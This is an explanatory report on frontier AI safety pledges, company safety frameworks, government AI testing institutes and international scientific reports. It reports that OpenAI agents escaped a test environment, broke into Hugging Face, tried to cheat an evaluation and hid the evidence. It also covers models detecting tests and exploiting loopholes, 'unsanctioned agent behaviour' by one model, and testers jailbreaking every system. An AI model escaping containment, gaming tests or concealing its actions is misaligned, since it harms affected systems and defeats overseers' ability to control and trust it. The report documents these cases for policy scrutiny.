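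METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve documents. Nine companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine described when they would halt a release, and eight described when they would halt development. Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did all three. Amazon and xAI said when they would hold back a release but not when they would stop developing a model, while Magic did the opposite.

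Cohere did none of the three. Its framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. It leaves out nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and models that copy themselves because, Cohere argues, research on these dangers is still immature. That is a defensible scientific opinion, but the company had promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and it met the deadline without setting any.

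The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover finding risks, measuring them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible, and each area counts for a quarter of the total. A company scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two more researchers then checked all the results for consistency.

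The Future of Life Institute's index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety tests, past incidents and whistleblower protection.

| Company | Score for its framework, Stelling and colleagues | Grade for its framework, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
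| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | – | – |
| Amazon | 18% | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| NVIDIA | 16% | – | – |
| Magic | 11% | – | – |
| Naver | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | – | – |
| Z.ai (signed, no framework) | – | D- | D- |
| Mistral (signed, no framework) | – | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (never signed) | – | D- | D- |
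| DeepSeek (never signed) | – | F | F |

The percentages are very low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues call their own criteria aspirational. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied its competitors' best answer to each criterion. The result was 54%, three times the median of 18%, so most companies could do much better by adopting practices already in use.

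All twelve companies scored below 25% for stating how much risk they are willing to accept, and seven scored nothing for internal audit. Almost none described how they would look for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Several measured their own risk against that of competitors, so each could still claim to add little danger if the whole industry became more careless.

These scores have limits. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers graded what companies wrote, so a company's score reflects the quality of its document rather than how careful the company is. Other graders disagree about the middle of the ranking. AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead.

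The institute's grading isn't fully independent confirmation either. It used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the frameworks, though its own panel decided the grades. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and its panel includes Stuart Russell, who has called for binding law. Still, the grades allow a useful comparison between companies that signed in Seoul and companies that did not. Z.ai, which signed, received the same grades as Alibaba, which did not. Mistral, which signed, also received the same grades as DeepSeek, which did not. Signing without a framework to back it up seems to have made no difference to the grades.

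### Whether companies followed their own frameworks

xAI shows how a company can avoid breaking its thresholds. Its draft framework included specific limits on capabilities. In July 2025 it released a model, Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the limits in the draft. In August it published the final version without those limits. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. METR still counts xAI among the companies with thresholds, because its final framework contains other numerical benchmarks.

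It is harder to tell whether the other companies follow their frameworks, since most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Two years after the Seoul summit, the institute's index lists Anthropic and Meta as having "substantially implemented" their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. Anthropic's rating comes from its own answers to a survey.

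The Seoul signatories also agreed to give trusted outsiders, including their home governments, details that they could not make public. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of a serious incident. Google DeepMind "aims" to inform governments if a model poses a serious danger that the company cannot contain. Through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members have agreed to exchange information on threats and weaknesses. The association announced in February 2026 that they had done so, but did not say which companies had shared what. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies kept this promise.

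### The promises to the White House

Researchers have tested the older American promises more systematically. In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. They agreed to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it), reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated content. The companies also promised to report what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change. They intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

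The promises are too vague to grade directly, so *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* breaks them into 30 yes-or-no questions, each using the original wording. The promise on risks to society, for instance, becomes four questions: whether the company empowers its safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Two researchers independently answered all 30 questions for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

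The average score was just over 50%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%.

All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insiders who might steal a model. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who find flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing private information with the government, because they had agreed to give its AI safety institute access to their models.

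This pattern suggests, but does not prove, that companies keep easy promises and neglect demanding ones. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had promised to report publicly on only one of the eight commitments. A company may also have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to protect weights made little sense for them. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated content, is inflated because companies that make no image or audio models passed automatically. The average for the eight that do make them was 84%.

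Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, against 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that matched the commitments. If so, the commitments changed companies' behavior less than the scores suggest. The study has no measurements from before the companies signed, so it cannot settle this.

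The companies judged themselves more favorably. Meta counted its public documents as fulfilling its promise to share information with others, although it had separately promised to publish such documents. Salesforce took credit for a scheme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. The White House had set up no process for checking either claim. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report soon after making a promise, for example within six months, listing what they did about each part of it and whether they would have done it anyway.

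### The G7 code and the New Delhi promises

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, came closer to this with its Hiroshima Process. In 2023 it adopted a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, with eleven commitments on subjects such as risk management, data protection and security. Companies do not sign the code as they signed the White House commitments, but since February 2025 they have been able to fill in a standard questionnaire on how they assess risks, protect their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes every answer in full, so readers can compare companies.

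By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted substantial reports, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta, xAI and Mistral, which are also from G7 countries, had submitted nothing. Neither had Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai, which are from China, a country outside the G7. Filling in a questionnaire does not slow down any model, so fear of competitors is a poor explanation for why Meta, xAI and Mistral did not report. However, the companies that did not report broke no promise by doing so, and the submitted reports are the companies' own descriptions of themselves.

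The two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026, on usage statistics and on testing in neglected languages and cultures, are even harder to assess. Anyone can check whether a company has published usage statistics, but several companies had started doing so before the summit, so a new release is weak evidence that the promise had any effect. Judging whether testing has improved requires a baseline, such as how many languages a company tested in 2025 and how well its safeguards worked in each. The institute's 2026 index has separate indicators for the Seoul commitments and the G7 questionnaire but none for New Delhi.

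### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

Anthropic's framework scored highest in both assessments, but the company has also made the best-documented retreat from its commitments. Part of its 2023 policy worked as intended before then.

To meet its standard on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It activated the full set of safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025, and says the policy prompted this work. This is the company's own account, but it describes a specific change in practice, which most signatories of such promises cannot do.

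Anthropic had been weakening its promise to pause for some time. The original policy allowed it to relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly malicious developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that the second version, from October 2024, added a much broader exception for lax competitors. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

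Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. Besides the argument about careless rivals setting the pace, it gave three other reasons. Its test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case for other companies to slow down too, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the highest levels of its policy would have required protections that it might never achieve alone. RAND had judged the strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

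Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". The company dropped its promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

Under its old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors were lax. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also removed a threshold that would have obliged it to make a detailed case that the risks were acceptable once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The remaining threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

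In exchange, Anthropic promised more openness. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which covers some models it uses only internally and explains why it decided to go ahead. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it will grade itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. Outside experts must review a report only if it involves an extremely capable model and Anthropic has cut a significant amount from the public version. No model counted as extremely capable in February 2026.

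Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it cautiously. They had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and think it is better to admit the problem openly. But they also say the company gave up a credible way to warn governments, because a report that calls the risk unacceptable and still defends the release will not cause as much alarm as a pause would have.

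Their other objections are harder for Anthropic to answer. If the obstacle is competitors who will not slow down, the company should have pushed harder for laws that make them. Amodei did call for such a law in November, nine months later. Anthropic could also have made new promises that would put it at little disadvantage and that it could keep however fast its rivals moved, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases its most capable models.

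The panel for the Future of Life Institute was harsher. It accused the leading companies of "moving" the goalposts and recommended that Anthropic restore its commitment to pause. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated similar commitments. Williams and Freund had feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse. But some of the weakening came earlier. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that companies were loosening their frameworks without explaining why.

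Anthropic did explain its reasons, which probably keeps it within the Seoul commitments, because they allow a company to change its approach if it publishes why. A weakness of the commitments is that the company that signed them also decides whether a model has reached the threshold, what must follow, and when to replace the rules. Anthropic's new goals have changed too. By July 2026 Anthropic (2026) had declared one fulfilled, reworded the timetable for another, and said it doubted that isolated computer networks, one of its ideas for better security, would be feasible within a year or two. METR's *Published company policies* lists three revisions of the main policy in April and May 2026, followed by a fourth, version 3.4. Outsiders can follow these changes closely but cannot block them.

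In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. Each made this conditional on several well-resourced companies in multiple countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. None committed to going first, and none defined what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. Five months after the index reported this, Anthropic went first by delaying training for six weeks. Its written policy had been a poor guide to its conduct, since it postponed a model only after withdrawing its promise to do so.

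## Whether the government testing bodies lasted

Under the Seoul commitments, developers set their own thresholds and supply most of the evidence on whether they respect them. Governments created AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit to add outside testing. The two leading institutes, in Britain and the United States, still exist. The British institute has survived two changes of prime minister and now sits in the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The American institute has been renamed twice, has about an eighth of the British institute's budget and has had no permanent head since July 2026. Neither can force a company to hand over a model, and in September 2026 Anthropic launched a model that the British institute had not tested.

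### What the testers do

Sunak argued that some tests are a job for governments. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a UK government paper, explains that these tests require very sensitive knowledge. Someone who checks whether a model gives correct advice on a chemical weapon has to know the correct answer. The government also said that developers' safety research followed no common standard, and it hoped that the institute's evidence would later support international rules. Eastern Eye recalled in August 2026 that critics had thought the institute might slow innovation or repeat work that companies already did.

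The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, tests leading models before release, briefs British and allied policymakers, and funds research. It measures what a model can do by setting it tasks of increasing difficulty. In biology, it also compares people who use a model with people who don't. Non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

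Staff at the AI Security Institute test safeguards by looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said in December 2025 that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. They still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested.

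That improvement comes close to being an effect rather than an output, because the institute works with developers to fix the weaknesses it finds. How much the institute contributed is unclear, because it attributes most of the difference between companies to how much effort each puts into its defences, and developers have commercial and legal reasons to strengthen them anyway.

### New names and narrower missions

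Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, within days of refusing to sign the Paris statement. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said the institute's scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". They would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and how AI could undermine human control. The institute would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, according to a statement to the UK Parliament.

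The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of regulation "under the guise of national security". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as more or less the same. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the president's preferred term for AI.

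| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original name, 2023 | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
| Name in late 2026 | AI Security Institute | CAISSI |
| Part of | Cabinet Office; previously the technology department | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department |
| Annual budget | About $80 million, going by the ratio to the American budget | $10 million |
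| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | Acting director, who also runs NIST |
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |

The budget comparison comes from Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* quotes a British government spokesperson calling the institute the "best-funded, best-resourced" of its kind in the world. Kyle had described its staff as the largest government team in the field. The latest British Budget put £500 million into a fund that covers testing frontier AI as well as cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

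NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the American centre's current mission, which is to evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list does not include loss of human control. The word "demonstrable" could exclude the risks that most worried the states at Bletchley, because a danger that nobody has yet observed is hard to demonstrate. The centre must also assess foreign models and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad. Britain's institute has no comparable duty to promote its own country's industry.

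Some of the narrowing began earlier. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) writes that the first plans for the American institute, under President Biden, included a working group on society and technology, which officials turned into a group on safety and security. Neither country's testers now give much attention to discrimination, so the harms that Amnesty International raised after New Delhi are left to other regulators, where they exist.

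The American centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 officials pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days into the job. White House staff had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July.

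In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften awkward findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Outsiders will struggle to tell which has happened, because the centre has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped.

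### Whether companies let governments test

The developers at Bletchley agreed to support independent testing of their next models. They did not say how long before release testers would get a model, or which government's testers would get it. By the Seoul summit six months later, Computer Weekly was citing reports that some companies had not given the promised access.

Access then improved. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024. That November, the British and American institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, though its count leaves out Meta.

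By then the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to answer it, and someone who later breaks the safeguards could get that answer. Testers need both versions to know how much depends on the safeguards.

Britain's institute also did well for a while. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it.

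Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September. It had given American organisations early access but left out the British institute for the first time, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Nobody has confirmed why. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, and Washington had already temporarily restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the White House had asked both companies to hold models back from the British until American officials had tested them.

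If those reports are right, the understanding began to fail because of a government, which critics of voluntary promises don't usually predict. A breach would also be hard to prove, because Anthropic could say that American testers provided the "appropriate independent evaluation" that companies had agreed to support at Bletchley, and a request to wait is milder than a refusal. But if the British institute gets a model late, it has less time to find flaws, and if it never gets the model, it has to rely on what the developer and Washington choose to share.

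### The international network

The network of institutes that leaders proposed in Seoul has also survived. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator in December 2025. A minister told Parliament in January 2026 that it had ten members, including Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya, Singapore and the United States, but did not name China (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)).

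The new name drops the word "safety", as the British and American institutes have done, and describes a scientific network more than a regulatory one. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published a post on "international consensus and open questions" in evaluations, in which the network's members looked ahead to the New Delhi summit.

Governments in the network do not have to require its tests at home. Supporters of the summits see such a requirement as the step from shared science to law, but the American centre's instructions make it less likely. The centre's officials must "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards and resist foreign regulation they consider burdensome, and other members might want to use the network's methods in that kind of regulation. American participation is still valuable because most frontier developers are in the United States and the centre's testers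 have seen models that nobody else has.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) gave the British institute's most prominent advice to date in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up. They thought that "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

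Burnham read the main conclusion to a committee of MPs the next day. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reported that the directors were equally unsure how far AI could go in building its successors.

They hedged less about the present, writing that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence the techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems. The institute's staff have got past every system's safeguards in its own tests, which supports the first claim.

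Its measurements also show fast progress. The length of hacking task that models could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in under five, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This is evidence about one skill and doesn't show that AI can run a research programme without people. The companies hold the best evidence on that.

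UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, summarising a Politico report, adds that signs of AI self-improvement might appear only after it had begun. If so, waiting for clear proof would be a mistake. The warning is also hard to disprove, because a lack of signs wouldn't show that self-improvement hadn't started.

The warning from De Zoete, a co-author of the Oxford memo, fits the policy he has long supported. But he and Burnikell stated their uncertainty, and Burnham repeated it to MPs.

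The Prime Minister's Office (2026) published the government's response in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* on 30 November, the day it released the letter. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. The institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to companies that want their models independently evaluated.

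It is unclear how much of this the letter caused. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before its date, and the previous week an attack that officials thought AI had enabled had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. Still, Burnham quoted his own government's testers when he explained his policy to Parliament, whereas Sunak had to rely on a statement by outside experts in 2023. The response gave those testers no new legal powers, and the bill Burnham promised to pass covers the cyber security of essential services, data centres and IT providers.

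### Testing by invitation

The institutes can still achieve a lot when developers cooperate voluntarily. They offer developers expertise and secret knowledge that a company cannot hire, and a government's early warning can help people who never see the model. In April 2026 British testers found Mythos substantially better at hacking than any model they had assessed before, and ministers told businesses about this in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. This required access to the model but no statute.

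When testing depends on a developer's consent, the findings don't bind the developer, which can launch a model even if testers broke its safeguards the day before. Testers who rely on developers' goodwill also have a reason to be lenient. The British institute has not obviously been lenient, since it published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. Anthropic withheld that model's successor soon afterwards, though nothing shows that the two events are connected.

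In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers would give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a minister, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). That makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software but does little about a model that is dangerous before anyone has bought it. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a committee chair in the UK Parliament asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

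MPs have had trouble getting a meeting with the institute. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete in September that the institute had taken almost two months to answer his committee's request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date when members would be away. A law could require the institute to report to Parliament as well as to ministers.

In the United States, a draft bill published in June by the House Science Committee (2026) would write the centre's duties into law and require the government to appoint a qualified director within three months. That would have helped with the vacancy, but a company could still refuse a test unless the law also required it to take part. In May, the administration considered mandatory reviews before release. In August it instead finalised a voluntary framework, which it had still not published in September,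 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told IT Pro that Britain "shouldn't need their permission" and should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. Britain could do the same with testing, but a developer might then release its models there later or not at all, leaving the institute with even less to examine. The EU is a larger market and harder to abandon, and its AI Act already lets the Commission run its own evaluations of general-purpose models.

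## What the international scientific reports found and who used them

Britain's AI Security Institute also helps to run the International AI Safety Report, the main attempt to give governments the same evidence about frontier AI. A UN panel of 40 experts began publishing its own reports in July 2026. Both series conclude that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or control it. Ministers have written forewords to the Safety Report and discussed it at summits, but it is hard to show that either series changed a decision. The clearest effect came from an earlier UN report that, unlike these, gave advice. It recommended that governments create a scientific panel, and they created one.

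### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Yoshua Bengio has chaired every edition of the report. For the 2026 edition, he led a team of more than 30 writers, and over 100 experts contributed in all. The writers sent early drafts to specialists, then a full draft to an advisory panel, senior researchers such as Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, and reviewers from companies and civil society. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the writers took up comments "where appropriate" and had full discretion over the content. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member of the advisory panel, according to a short summary of the edition (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

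A government can therefore choose an adviser to the Safety Report but cannot delete a sentence from it. By contrast, member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) approve the summary of each report line by line. This is slow and lets an oil exporter press for softer wording, but every government has then accepted the result. No government has accepted the Safety Report in this way, so none has to explain why it ignores a finding.

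The writers are independent, but they work with governments and AI companies. Staff of the British institute share the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal to which Bengio belongs. Governments nominated advisers for Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), including officials, such as a member of the EU's AI Office, and academics, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 draft, which assesses models like theirs. They know more about those models than anyone else, so excluding them would have made the report less accurate.

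Some of the writers have also taken positions on policies that governments and companies are debating. Lucia Velasco co-wrote the Oxford memo on the future of the summits, and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI helped grade companies' safety frameworks.

### How the findings changed

Bengio's team finished the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) in six months. In its foreword, he noted that experts agreed on some points and disagreed on others, especially about what future AI will be able to do. The first full edition, published in January 2025, was nearly 300 pages long.

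By October 2025 the team had decided that the field was moving too quickly "for a single yearly publication to keep pace", as Bengio (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first of two shorter updates. New training methods had taught models to reason step by step and to work alone for longer, which affected the risks from biology, hacking and the models themselves.

The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. This edition drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable models. It leaves the wider effects to others, including the UN panel, whose first findings appear in the last column below.

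| Subject | Safety Report, January 2025 | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that AI agents can do, by the time a human programmer would need | Under 10 minutes | About half an hour | The length of some tasks doubles every four to seven months |
| People using AI every week | – | At least 700 million | Over a billion |
| Biological weapons | Models can write guides beyond PhD-level expertise; unclear whether novices could use them | Several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that models would help novices | AI is lowering the expertise needed; the size of the risk is poorly understood |
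| Loss of control | – | Current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving | Nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems |
| Jobs | – | No effect on overall employment; some signs of less demand for junior staff in exposed occupations | Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% relative to others; almost no effect in Denmark |

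(The task lengths for both years come from the 2026 edition.)

Developers tested their models, could not rule out that a novice could use one to build a biological weapon, and released them with extra protections. They did not show that a novice could do so. Bengio and colleagues add that it remains difficult to say how much the need for materials and equipment still holds novices back.

On hacking, the 2026 edition cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software, but it leaves open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from this. It is more confident about people using AI to deceive others. In the studies it cites, readers mistook AI-written text for human writing 77% of the time, and listeners mistook AI voices for real speakers 80% of the time, as the Kenyan newspaper The Standard noted in *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*.

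Opinion moved furthest on whether AI systems could escape human control. In January 2025 Bengio thought that agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were still poor at long-term planning. He told the Guardian that a system unable to plan far ahead could hardly "escape our control", in an article republished as e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. Thirteen months later, at the New Delhi summit, he named agents as a key emerging risk because they could now run for long periods, log in to other systems, use the internet and interact with one another, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026).

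The International AI Safety Report 2026 also found that safety tests had become less reliable. More models could tell a test from real use, and more exploited loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability might therefore go unnoticed until after release.

### The UN's own scientists

The UN began with an advisory report. In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI to recommend how countries should govern AI together. Its members called their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a "majority consensus", so nobody had to endorse every point. They first asked for a scientific expert group modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024).

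Governments committed to creating a panel in the Global Digital Compact that same month. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states. The Assembly approved the panel's membership in February 2026, when Guterres promised "rigorous, independent scientific insight" for every country, whatever its technological capacity (Euronews, 2026).

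The advisory body deserves only part of the credit, because diplomats were already negotiating the Compact when it published its final report. A panel is also an easy recommendation for governments to accept, because it costs them little and does not oblige them to do anything.

The 40 members come from 37 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The resolution limits the panel to civilian uses of AI, so it cannot assess human control over military decisions, a subject on which Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in November 2026.

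The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half and published it on 1 July 2026. The report covers much of the same ground as the Safety Report but gives far more space to who builds AI and who benefits. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Companies, rather than universities or governments, produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. Each company therefore decides for itself what data to train on, which safeguards to use and when a model is ready.

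AI developers build and test their models for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel also describes successes. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and it saved the sight of thousands because clinics were already there to treat the patients it identified. Both examples support the argument that poorer countries need more than access to a model.

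The panel counted over 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from codes of ethics to statutes, which cover most of the promises and laws that governments point to. It found that few of the people who use these instruments measure whether they work, and it says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about their effectiveness.

### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face during an internal test. The panel's first thematic brief, a shorter report on one subject, covered this incident and was released on 21 September as world leaders gathered in New York. According to the brief, the agents had left their restricted test environment and were trying to cheat on the evaluation and hide the evidence, a goal nobody had given them.

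The panel uses the case to distinguish two kinds of failure. A system that gives wrong answers because it lacks knowledge will usually improve as its developers make it more capable, but one that pursues a goal its users do not want becomes more dangerous, because it plans better. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes this passage at length.

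Researchers had warned that an AI system could escape control if it had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to. Bengio said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". A press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two possible explanations. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, which a company can fix with better isolation and monitoring. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they did, in which case better isolation would help only until the agents learned to plan around it.

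The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as reassuring. It also defines loss of control more broadly than Bengio and colleagues did in February. They meant a situation with "no clear path to regaining control", whereas the panel means any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Someone stopped the OpenAI agents, so the incident does not prove the February edition wrong, but it does show that the abilities Bengio and colleagues were watching had arrived within months.

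### Evidence that comes too late

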